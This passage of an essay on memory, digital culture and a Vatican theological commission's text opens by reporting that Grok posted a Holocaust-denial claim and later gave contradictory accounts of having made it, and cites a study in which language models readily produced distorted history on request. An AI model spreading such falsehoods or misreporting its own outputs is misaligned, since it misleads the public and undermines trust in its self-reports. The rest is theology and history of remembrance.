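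The museum answered with archival records, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz*. The SS did use the pesticide Zyklon B to disinfect clothing at the camp, and on 30 July 1943 it listed every room it used for that purpose. The gas chambers are not on the list, which refutes the lie even if no living person remembers it. Plans of some of the crematoria also show undressing rooms, openings for dropping in the pesticide and lifts for moving bodies.

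Grok had similar lapses before its November post. In May 2025 it posted doubts about the figure of six million, which xAI, its developer, blamed on an unauthorised change. In July it posted praise of Hitler. After the November post, it wrote that its claim was false and came from "unfiltered training data", but elsewhere it wrote that it had never made the claim. A chatbot's explanation of its own mistakes is weak evidence, even when it is consistent.

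Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X, since denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. They searched the company's offices in February 2026, and in May they opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). X has denied wrongdoing, according to DW.

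The setting of Grok's post matters more for the Commission's argument. A user had asked the question in a thread under a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier, and denying the Holocaust is different from forgetting it. Musk had said after the July incident that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

Ortu and colleagues measured this kind of compliance. They collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries, each with a factual account and a distorted one that a government or movement had promoted. They then asked five mid-sized language models to write about the events in formats such as news articles, museum labels and speeches. When the request was neutral, between 11% and 32% of the answers were no closer to the factual account than to the distorted one. When the request called for the distorted version, the share rose to between 81% and 97%. A small version of Grok did best on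 the neutral requests.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because no professional historians helped compile the events and other language models judged the answers. Writing a false speech on request also isn't always harmful, since a teacher might want one for pupils to critique. But the size of the difference suggests that, as sources of false history, these models are most useful to people who already know which falsehood they want.

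### Invented victims on social media

In May 2025 the Auschwitz museum warned against Facebook posts with AI-made pictures of the camp's victims, as The Peninsula's *Auschwitz museum warns against fake AI images of victims* (2025) reported. The museum has long posted real photographs of victims with their names and short biographies. A page called "90's History" had taken names, dates and details of their lives from the museum's posts and added made-up faces. "These are not real photos of the victims," the museum wrote, according to The Jerusalem Post.

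Other pages invented the people as well. One post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and identified her as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died at Auschwitz. She never existed, according to CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025). Fact-checkers at the AFP news agency found that a camp musician called "Henek" was also invented, and CEDMO published their findings. By 2026 spam pages were also making pictures of real survivors, including the Australian author Eddie Jaku as a child. Most of those pages operated from Pakistan, according to AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*.

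Many of the people behind these posts seem to want money, a motive that §70 leaves out. Platforms pay popular accounts, and a post about a murdered child attracts attention. In an open letter of 13 January 2026, German memorials and archives distinguished such "content farms" from people who use the images to spread revisionism or blur the roles of victim and perpetrator. The letter, which the Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte published as *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), also warns that users increasingly question authentic documents. This is plausible, but the memorials give no measurements to support it.

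*AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin's analysis for the Neuengamme memorial in Hamburg, examines the images in the most detail. He collected 100 AI-made Facebook posts about concentration camps from June to August 2026. A third showed prisoners helping or comforting one another, 28% showed grateful prisoners with their liberators, and only 11% showed dead or badly injured prisoners. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. None of them went viral, and half had no more than about 115 likes, so he considers their number the problem. He did not choose the posts at random, and he searched especially for Neuengamme, so the percentages may not hold for Facebook as a whole.

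Of the 42 posts with hashtags, 27 used #neverforget. This counts against the idea that forgetting comes first, because the posts appeal to people who already believe they should remember. A user who had never heard of the Holocaust, or didn't care about it, would have no reason to stop at Hannelore's picture. But the Commission is partly right, because a user who knew more about the camps would be harder to fool. The fakes therefore work best on people who care deeply about the Holocaust but know little about it.

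Fabricated stories about Holocaust victims can help deniers even when the people who invent them sympathize with the victims. In 1995 a Swiss musician who called himself Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, a prizewinning memoir of a childhood in the Nazi camps. After a journalist showed that he had spent the war in Switzerland, deniers used the book to cast doubt on real survivors. AI-generated victims give deniers thousands more such opportunities.

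Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial, in force since October 2020, doesn't cover a post that mourns an invented girl. When the museum reported two pages to Facebook's owner, Meta, the company replied that they broke none of its rules, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*. Bans on denial may still do some good. In 2021 researchers for UNESCO and the UN examined about 4,000 posts about the Holocaust and found that 49% of those on Telegram, which hardly moderated its content, denied or distorted it, compared with 8% on Facebook, though some of that gap must reflect who chooses Telegram.

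The memorials asked platforms to label all AI-made content and to stop paying accounts that distort history. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, backed labelling and, where necessary, removal (Daily Tribune, *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take*, 2026). About half a year later, Meta had labelled only 34% of the posts and 16% of the videos in Possin's collection. The media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt thinks platforms have little interest in regulating content because American politicians now readily call such regulation an attack on free speech (Leibniz-HBI, *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). Google, however, has since joined Weimer in funding protection against AI falsifications of history (Tachles, *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*).

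### False history among people who remember

Some people may distort the past because they remember it and find it painful. Psychologists call one form of this secondary antisemitism, a resentment of Jews as reminders of guilt. Roland Imhoff and Rainer Banse (2009) had German students read about the suffering of Jews at Auschwitz. Those who read that the victims' suffering continues today showed more prejudice afterwards, but only if they thought a lie detector would catch dishonest answers. Imhoff and Mario Messer later reported that several further experiments had failed to confirm the effect, so the idea remains reasonable but has poor experimental support.

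Russia is a good case for testing the Commission's claim on the scale of a whole country, because its people remember the Second World War well. Some 27 million Soviet citizens died in it, and Russians regularly tell pollsters that victory is the event in their history they are proudest of. In 2012 journalists in Tomsk started the Immortal Regiment, a march in which people carry portraits of relatives who lived through the war. The state soon took over the idea, and in 2015 Vladimir Putin led the Moscow march with a picture of his father.

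On 24 February 2022 Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine and gave "denazification" as one of its aims, though Ukraine had an elected Jewish president. The charge drew on real history and would have meant little to people who had forgotten the Second World War. As Makhortykh and colleagues explain, the Kremlin often uses the memory of Ukrainian nationalists such as Stepan Bandera's followers to demonise Ukrainians, and some of those nationalists did take part in killing Jews and Poles. The charge was false because it treated present-day Ukraine as the continuation of their movement.

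Russia's government also encourages forgetting. Since 2014 Russians have risked prison for spreading what a court considers false information about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. In December 2021, two months before the invasion of Ukraine, the Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, an organisation that had documented Stalin's victims for more than thirty years. The state thus made part of the past harder to learn about while keeping another part vivid. Forgetting was partly a result of what the Commission calls power games, as well as an opportunity for them. Pope Francis's account in *Fratelli tutti*, in which ambitious people want the young to ignore their history, describes this better than §70 does.

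The Immortal Regiment also shows a weakness in the Commission's idea of memory. A family that marches with a grandfather's portrait and then sends a grandson to fight supposed Nazis in Ukraine is recovering the past and acting on it, much as §67 recommends. Living memory can serve a lie even when it is sincere, shared and moving. To reject such memory, the Commission also needs a standard of truth or justice, such as the attention to other people's suffering in Metz's theology after Auschwitz.

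Much smaller falsehoods work in a similar way. In November 2026, a picture spread online of a masked activist painting "Free Palestine" on a statue of Anne Frank in Amsterdam. Summers found in *Anne Frank statue graffiti image is an AI-generated fake* that AI had produced the image, but that activists had vandalised a statue of her there several times. The image is only meaningful to people who know who Anne Frank was.

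### Testimony and archives against denial

Digital technology has also made denial easier to refute. The Arolsen Archives in Germany, which hold documents on about 17.5 million victims and survivors of Nazi persecution, have put most of their collection online, and volunteers help index the names. Anyone who doubts that Hannelore Kaufmann existed can search for her name, and families may find transport lists for relatives who disappeared.

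The USC Shoah Foundation, which Steven Spielberg founded in 1994, has more than 50,000 video interviews, most of them with Holocaust survivors. For its project Dimensions in Testimony, survivors spent several days answering questions on camera, sometimes a thousand or more. When a museum visitor asks a question, software looks for the recorded answer that fits best and plays it, simulating a conversation in the survivor's own words.

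There is little evidence on how much pupils learn from such testimony. The most useful experiment was about a different subject, the peaceful revolution in East Germany. Christiane Bertram, Wolfgang Wagner and Ulrich Trautwein (2017) randomly assigned 35 German school classes to learn about it from an eyewitness in person, on video or in a written transcript, or to have no such lessons. Pupils who met the witness were the most enthusiastic and believed they had learned the most. But they did worse in tests of historical understanding than those who had used the video or the transcript, perhaps because it is harder to question a person in front of you. The result is encouraging for recorded testimony, since few Holocaust survivors are still alive to visit schools. The experiment doesn't show whether pupils who have seen such a recording are better at recognising denial years later.

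There is better evidence that facts can change the minds of people who already believe something false. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. This partly supports the Commission, because people who were persuaded by evidence must have lacked some of it before. But about four-fifths of the belief remained, and few of the participants can have built their lives around the theory they believed, as Irving did.

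Some institutions now want to go beyond recordings. Germany's Social Democratic Party has used AI to make a woman whom the Nazis persecuted speak again, and other institutions plan similar avatars. Ginsburg (2026), in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, condemns this as sacrilege. There is also a practical objection. In Dimensions in Testimony, if a survivor never answered a question on camera, the software plays a clip of them saying they can't answer it. An avatar that generates its own sentences can always produce an answer, and unless its makers restrict it to the person's recorded words, pupils can't tell which sentences that person ever said.

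## The Christian account of time offered as an answer

People can remember sincerely and still support a lie, so remembering more will not by itself repair a society's sense of history. The International Theological Commission argues that people need to recover "the origin and ultimate goal of history" (§72), and that they can find the meaning of both in Jesus Christ.

### History with an origin and a goal

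Christians believe that God created the world for a purpose, became a human being in Jesus, and will one day complete history by raising the dead and giving them justice. History therefore begins with creation and has this completion as its goal. Jesus connects the two, since Christians think his life, death and resurrection have already shown what the goal is like.

Christian faith depends on historical events. A student can master geometry without knowing who Euclid was, but someone who forgot the Israelites' escape from Egypt and the execution of Jesus would have little Christianity left. The creed that Catholics recite on Sundays names Pontius Pilate, the Roman governor under whom Jesus died. This is why the Commission calls historical consciousness a "constitutive element" of the faith (§65).

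In §66, "Quo vadis, humanitas?" also describes a "symbolic or 'sacramental' structure" in historical events. A sacrament, such as baptism, is a visible act through which Catholics believe God gives something invisible. Events can likewise have meaning that a camera would not record. When East Berliners walked through the border crossings on 9 November 1989, almost everyone watching understood that the division of Europe was ending. The Commission concludes that people should look for the ultimate purpose of events as well as their causes. Without faith, this doesn't follow, because events can mean a great deal to the people involved even if history as a whole has no purpose.

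The next idea is that eternity enters time. Boethius, a Roman philosopher who wrote in prison around 524, defined eternity as possessing the whole of an endless life at once, and theologians do not usually use the word to mean a very long time. People live their lives one moment at a time. Christians believe that in Jesus the eternal God lived a human life in this way, with a childhood to look back on and a death to expect. In §73 the Commission calls this "the fullness of time", a phrase from Paul's letter to the Galatians.

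In the Christian account, events keep their order. God's promise to Abraham comes before Jesus, and the resurrection of the dead is still to come. The account therefore differs from the use of technology to "make all times contemporary", which the Commission condemns in §68, though the two may seem close. Unlike a record from 1956, which someone can open without owing anybody anything, a promise binds the person who made it and gives those who heard it something to wait for.

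The present matters in this account because it is the only time in which people can act. The Commission calls it "privileged and unrepeatable" (§65) and uses the Greek word *kairos*, the right or decisive moment (§84). Suppose two brothers have not spoken since they quarrelled over their father's house. If one of them is dying, an hour tonight may be the last chance to call, even though it is no longer than any other hour. The caller has to remember the quarrel and also hope for a reconciliation.

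Much of this account doesn't require religion. In §72 the Commission lists "past experience, present initiative and future expectation", which is very close to the scheme in the third volume of Paul Ricoeur's *Time and Narrative*. Ricoeur took experience and expectation from Reinhart Koselleck and placed initiative, the power to begin something, between them. He concluded that people should keep their hopes definite enough to act on and stop treating the past as finished, since it is full of plans that people abandoned or were prevented from carrying out. The Commission adds eternity as the "horizon" of all three.

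In §74, the Commission tries to prevent readers from concluding that they can simply wait for God to complete history. It says that God's gifts grow only in people who take responsibility for them, and refers to the parable of the talents, in which a master entrusts money to three servants and condemns the one who buries his share. It also cites *Gaudium et spes*, in which the Second Vatican Council taught that hope for a new earth should make people care more about this one.

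### Mary's song, line by line

The Commission's example of this experience of time is the Magnificat, Mary's song in the Gospel of Luke (1:46–55). After learning that she will be the mother of Jesus, Mary visits her relative Elizabeth, who is also pregnant, and answers Elizabeth's greeting with the song.

| Verse | What Mary sings, in paraphrase | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 46–47 | She praises God and rejoices in him. | Present |
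| 48a | God has noticed her, a servant of low standing. | Recent past |
| 48b | From now on every generation will call her blessed. | Future |
| 49 | God, who is holy, has done great things for her. | Recent past |
| 50 | God is merciful to those who fear him, generation after generation. | All three |
| 51 | God has shown his strength and scattered the proud. | Israel's past |
| 52 | God has pulled rulers from their thrones and raised the lowly. | Israel's past |
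| 53 | God has fed the hungry and sent the rich away with nothing. | Israel's past |
| 54–55 | God has helped Israel and remembered his mercy, as he promised Abraham and his descendants for ever. | Distant past and open future |

Mary starts with her own situation and ends with that of her whole people. In verse 50 she connects the two by presenting what has happened to her as one more example of how God has treated every generation. The Commission likewise writes that her experience "echoes" that of the people of God (§75).

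In the Greek text of Luke 1:51–53, Mary says in the past tense that God has brought down rulers and sent the rich away empty, although Herod was still on his throne and the rich had not gone hungry. Some interpreters think she is recalling events such as the escape from Egypt. Others think she is describing how God generally acts, or that she is so sure of the future that she describes it as already done. On any of these readings, she expects more from God because of what she remembers.

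Mary also remembers by borrowing from an older song. Much of hers resembles the one in the First Book of Samuel in which Hannah, long childless, thanks God for a son and sings that God lifts the poor from the dust. Mary uses Hannah's words to understand her own pregnancy, which is a good example of what the Commission means by recovering the past in the present.

Many biblical scholars doubt that Mary composed the song. Raymond Brown, an American Catholic priest, argued in *The Birth of the Messiah* (1977) that Luke took it from a group of early Jewish Christians. If so, it is better evidence of how that group remembered than of what Mary thought. The example still works because the Commission uses it to illustrate a kind of memory, and a community's memory suits its argument about peoples. Catholics still sing the Magnificat every day at evening prayer, which places them among the generations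 that verse 48 is about.

The Commission quotes the song's line about God's strength and, after an ellipsis, its line about the lowly, then breaks off. It omits the scattered proud, the dethroned rulers, the rich who leave with nothing, and the verse in which God remembers. These omissions make the song gentler than Luke's, though perhaps the theologians only wanted to save space.

### Metz's dangerous memory

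Johann Baptist Metz, the theologian behind the Commission's "anamnestic culture", believed that memory has lost its purpose if it disturbs nobody. Near the end of the Second World War, when he was a sixteen-year-old conscript, his commander sent him to headquarters with a message. He returned the next morning to find the rest of his company dead, more than a hundred soldiers, most of them very young. He often told this story to explain why he could not write theology as if such things had not happened.

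In *Faith in History and Society* (1977), Metz distinguished comfortable memories, in which the past becomes a refuge from the present, from dangerous ones, which make people question what they have learned to accept. A clothing manufacturer's photographs of smiling seamstresses on a summer outing might preserve a comfortable memory of its early days. On 25 March 1911, 146 workers, most of them young immigrant women, died in the Triangle factory fire in New York, many because a door was locked. Remembering the fire is dangerous in Metz's sense because it can lead people to ask whether workers could escape from a factory today. Frances Perkins, who saw workers jump from the windows, spent years campaigning for safer factories and later became the American secretary of labor.

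Metz's theology centres on the memory of one victim, Jesus, whom the authorities executed and whom Christians believe God raised. If God took the side of an executed man, nobody may treat the defeated as an acceptable loss for the sake of progress. Metz also insisted on remembering the suffering of strangers and even enemies. He was impressed that Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat, when they made peace, spoke of keeping the other side's suffering in mind. By this standard, a Russian family that honours a grandfather who fought the Nazis would also have to think of the suffering of the Ukrainians their grandson is fighting.

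The Commission comes closest to Metz in §97, where it asks Christians to see history "from the perspective of the victims". It warns of progress that "risks trampling over the corpses of the defeated" and denies that history can reach human fulfilment unless victims receive justice. But this passage comes 22 paragraphs after the Magnificat, in a discussion of peoples and belonging, and the Commission doesn't connect it with digital culture or name any of the victims.

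The document's closing paragraph, §164, is about the poor, whom technical development may sweep away as "collateral damage". The Commission wants Christians to watch, "as humble sentinels", for what new inventions do to the weakest, and to respond with generous help. Metz would have shared this concern for people whom technology harms now or may harm later, but he also wanted the dead to have a claim on the living, and §164 does not mention remembering anyone. The Commission had linked forgetting to neglect in §70, where it says that prosperous people who forget God also disregard his command to care for the poor.

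A dangerous memory of digital culture would have to begin with particular people, such as the workers in Kenya whom most ChatGPT users have never heard of. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that these workers had earned less than two dollars an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of abuse and violence so that OpenAI could make the chatbot safer.

Theologians have criticised Metz's use of memory too. Bruce Morrill, an American Jesuit, agreed with its aim in *Anamnesis as Dangerous Memory* (2000), but found that Metz wrote too little about worship, where Christians do their remembering. He turned to the Orthodox theologian Alexander Schmemann for an account of worship. In *Mit Blick auf die Täter* ("Looking at the perpetrators", 2006), Björn Krondorfer, Katharina von Kellenbach and Norbert Reck objected that German theologians after 1945 had said far more about suffering than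 about the people who caused it. A German who mourns the victims of Auschwitz may never ask what his own father did in the war. Metz's emphasis on suffering is open to this objection, although he demanded more honesty about Auschwitz than most of his colleagues.

Miroslav Volf disagrees about where memory should lead. Officers in the Yugoslav army interrogated him for months in 1984, and in *The End of Memory* (2006) he asks how he should remember them. He thinks victims must remember truthfully but warns that they can use the memory of a wrong as a weapon. He hopes that in the world to come, after justice and reconciliation, such wrongs will no longer come to mind. Metz feared any consolation so close to forgetting. The Commission has sympathy for both views. It distrusts a science that frees people "from the pain of memory" (§70), yet it praises the sacrament of reconciliation, in which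 Catholics confess their sins and receive forgiveness, because it lets them start afresh, "not from the experience of evil done or suffered" (§157).

### The Church's own forgetting

The Church recommends memory to others, so it also has to face its own past, as Pope Francis argued in his letter of 21 November 2024 on the study of Church history. Writing especially for future priests, he warned against an angelic picture of a Church without stains or wrinkles, and reminded them that the family tree of Jesus in Matthew's Gospel includes disreputable people and refers to King David's adultery. He wanted students to read early Christian writings themselves, not just summaries. He also asked historians to recover the lives of people who had left few traces because nobody had listened to them. This advice is closer to Metz, and more practical, than most of §§65–75.

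Leo XIV devotes part of the first chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas* to how Catholic social teaching developed. The teaching on slavery developed very late. According to the news report *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church's needle on slavery, just war*, he acknowledges that the Holy See helped "to regulate and legitimize forms of subjugation", including at times the enslavement of non-Christians. Several fifteenth-century papal bulls permitted Portuguese rulers to enslave non-Christians, and Gregory XVI did not condemn the slave trade as "inhuman" until 1839. Leo, whose ancestors include slaves and slaveowners, calls the delay "a wound in Christian memory".

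When Leo XIII wrote to the bishops of Brazil in 1888 to welcome abolition, he listed popes who had opposed slavery and left out those who had permitted it. One of these was Nicholas V, who authorised the king of Portugal to enslave Muslims and pagans in 1452, and whose bulls had remained available to scholars throughout. Leo's letter is an ideological reconstruction of the past in roughly the sense of §70, although computers played no part in it. The stored records later allowed historians to correct him, and Leo XIV has now made the correction part of the Church's teaching.

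The Commission had already addressed such matters in *Memory and Reconciliation* (2000), published days before John Paul II asked God's forgiveness for the sins of Catholics through the centuries. That document called for a "purification of memory", a re-examination of past wrongs that would free people from the resentment those wrongs had left. The Commission does not cite it in §§65–75. Doing so would have strengthened the case by showing readers that the theologians were recommending a discipline the Church had begun to apply to itself.

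The Church has also erased other peoples' historical memory. In 1562 the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned at least 27 Maya books at Maní in Yucatán because he believed they contained the devil's lies. Only four Maya books are known to survive. Landa later wrote an account of Maya life that includes notes on their script, and in the 1950s the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov used these notes to begin deciphering it.

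Landa's bonfire shows what can happen when people are sure that all histories belong to one story and that they know how it ends. Jews have had particular reason to fear such certainty, since for centuries Christians treated Jewish history as a preface that had ended with Jesus. The Commission anticipates this objection, writing of "respecting particular histories" (§73) and maintaining that unity in Christ does not "standardise" the riches of local cultures (§74). It also quotes John Paul II's teaching that the Holy Spirit is at work in "peoples, cultures and religions". If he was right, Landa, as a Christian, should have looked for signs of the Spirit in the books he burned.

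So the friar was wrong by the standards of the Commission's theology. But that theology still gives Christians final authority over what other people's histories mean, since a Maya or Jewish reader learns that their past is fulfilled in somebody else's saviour. Anyone with a comprehensive account of history, including Marxists and believers in progress, faces a similar difficulty. They can reduce it by letting others tell their own stories first and accepting correction from them. The popes did eventually accept correction on slavery.

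### Handing on the memory

The only practice the Commission names in §§72–75 is Mary's prayer. Later it discusses prayer in general (§102), the Eucharist (§156), reconciliation (§157) and cooperation between theologians, scientists and artists (§158). The Eucharist, or Mass, is the obvious remedy for a loss of anamnestic culture. The part of the service that recalls the death and resurrection of Jesus is called the anamnesis, and Catholics believe that in it the saving event becomes present to them. They also look forward to his return. Yet in §156 the Commission discusses the Eucharist as a source of unity and doesn't mention remembering.

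Jewish experience suggests that ritual can sustain memory very well. In *Zakhor* (1982), the historian Yosef Hayim Yerushalmi pointed out that the Hebrew Bible repeatedly commands Israel to remember, but that Jews wrote very little history between the first and sixteenth centuries. They remembered their past through prayers, fasts and festivals. Yerushalmi doubted that the books of modern historians, including his own, could replace this kind of memory.

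Rituals last only while people attend them. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrine office, published *Venite ad me* (2026) on 22 October. The document is about how Catholics hand on their faith, and it quotes Leo XIV's remark that in some parts of the world this transmission "has all but ceased". Mares (2026), in *Vatican's doctrine office publishes 'Venite ad Me' on passing on the faith*, highlights the document's complaint that "ever fewer parents" introduce their children to the Gospel.

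The Dicastery discusses digital technologies in the chapter on an "epochal change", between sections on a new, widespread culture and on "new frontiers of evangelization", thereby treating them as one part of a larger change. Attendance figures support this view. About half of German Catholics went to Mass on Sundays in 1950, roughly a fifth in 1990 and fewer than 7% in 2024. Most of the fall in numbers came before the web, so a living memory with its own weekly ritual, schools and clergy was already fading without digital culture.

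*Venite ad me* also contains a distinction similar to the one between living memory and stored data. Theologians call the content of belief *fides quae* and a person's act of trusting God *fides qua*. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith puts the act first and leaves the orderly teaching of doctrine to others. An unread catechism preserves the content, but nobody comes to believe through it until they read it or, more often, meet a believer. For this reason, the last chapter consists of testimonies from people who found or recovered their faith as adults, one of them after addiction.

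The Dicastery says it wants to "suggest concrete paths", but reviewers have not found many. Antoniazzi (2026), in *Venite ad me*, complains that the text offers catechists little practical direction. The Catholic Herald's *Vatican highlights catechesis and liturgy for spreading Faith in an 'epochal change'* (2026) calls it "notably vague". In its defence, the Dicastery describes the text as considerations to stimulate discussion, less precise than a doctrinal note, and bishops in Lagos and Lyon need different programmes. The Commission, whose subject is the nature of the human being, has the same excuse, but a parent who agrees with §§65–75 will still not know what to do at home.

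### Whether unbelievers can use the answer

The Commission offers its account of human life "to all" (§18) and claims that Christ answers expectations that everyone has about time (§72). Many people who share its worry about a closed present will not accept this answer, though the Commission can still be right about the problem.

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the idea of history moving towards a goal came from the Bible, and that modern believers in progress had kept the hope while dropping the God who justified it. He did not conclude that they should return to faith. He thought history, looked at honestly, shows no overall meaning. Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that the idea of progress had its own origins, among them the success of astronomy, and owed Christianity much less than Löwith supposed. If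 Blumenberg was right, people can have a hopeful sense of history without borrowing it from religion.

Karl Popper suggested a simpler answer in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that history has no meaning, but people can give it one by deciding what to work for, such as the end of slavery or of war. On this view, a society needs a memory of where it comes from and some aims worth pursuing, which is half of what the Commission asks for. The Commission would answer that people who choose their aims can also drop them when they become hard to pursue. That is true, but believers have often abandoned their aims too.

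Secular practices already meet much of the need. In the Netherlands, people stop for two minutes at 8 p.m. on 4 May to remember the dead of the Second World War and later conflicts. The next day they celebrate their liberation with festivals, moving from mourning to asking what freedom is for. In the 1930s and 1940s, members of Israeli kibbutzim, many of them atheists, wrote their own texts for the Passover meal. They kept the story of leaving slavery, reduced or removed God's part in it, and added their own migrations and harvests.

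Other practices bring the past to people who were not looking for it. Since the 1990s the German artist Gunter Demnig has been setting small brass plates into pavements outside the last homes that victims of the Nazis freely chose. More than 100,000 of these "stumbling stones" are now in place. Neighbours or school classes often research the names, and some come back to polish the brass. Charlotte Knobloch, a survivor who leads Munich's Jewish community, finds it degrading that people walk over the names, and the city doesn't allow the stones on public pavements.

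In Argentina, the military dictatorship of 1976–83 killed thousands of people and gave many of their babies to other families. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo have searched for these children since 1977. They persuaded geneticists to develop a test that could link a child to its grandparents, and a national data bank now stores the relatives' DNA. By 2025 they had identified about 140 grandchildren. Stored data and living memory are hard to separate here, because the grandmothers needed the DNA samples to prove who the children were, but the samples would be useless if nobody had kept looking. Their memory is also dangerous in Metz's sense, since it helped send kidnappers to prison.

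The grandmothers can't do anything comparable for their own murdered sons and daughters. Max Horkheimer raised this difficulty with his friend Walter Benjamin in 1937, after Benjamin had suggested that the past is never closed. Horkheimer answered that the slain are really slain, and that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in a Last Judgement. The Commission does believe in one, and in §98 it bases its hope of "full justice" on eternal life. It cites an encyclical in which Benedict XVI calls the need for justice perhaps the strongest argument for believing in eternal life. The need for justice does not prove that it will be met. But secular remembrance has no equivalent hope to offer, because it can honour the dead and protect the living but cannot bring the dead back.
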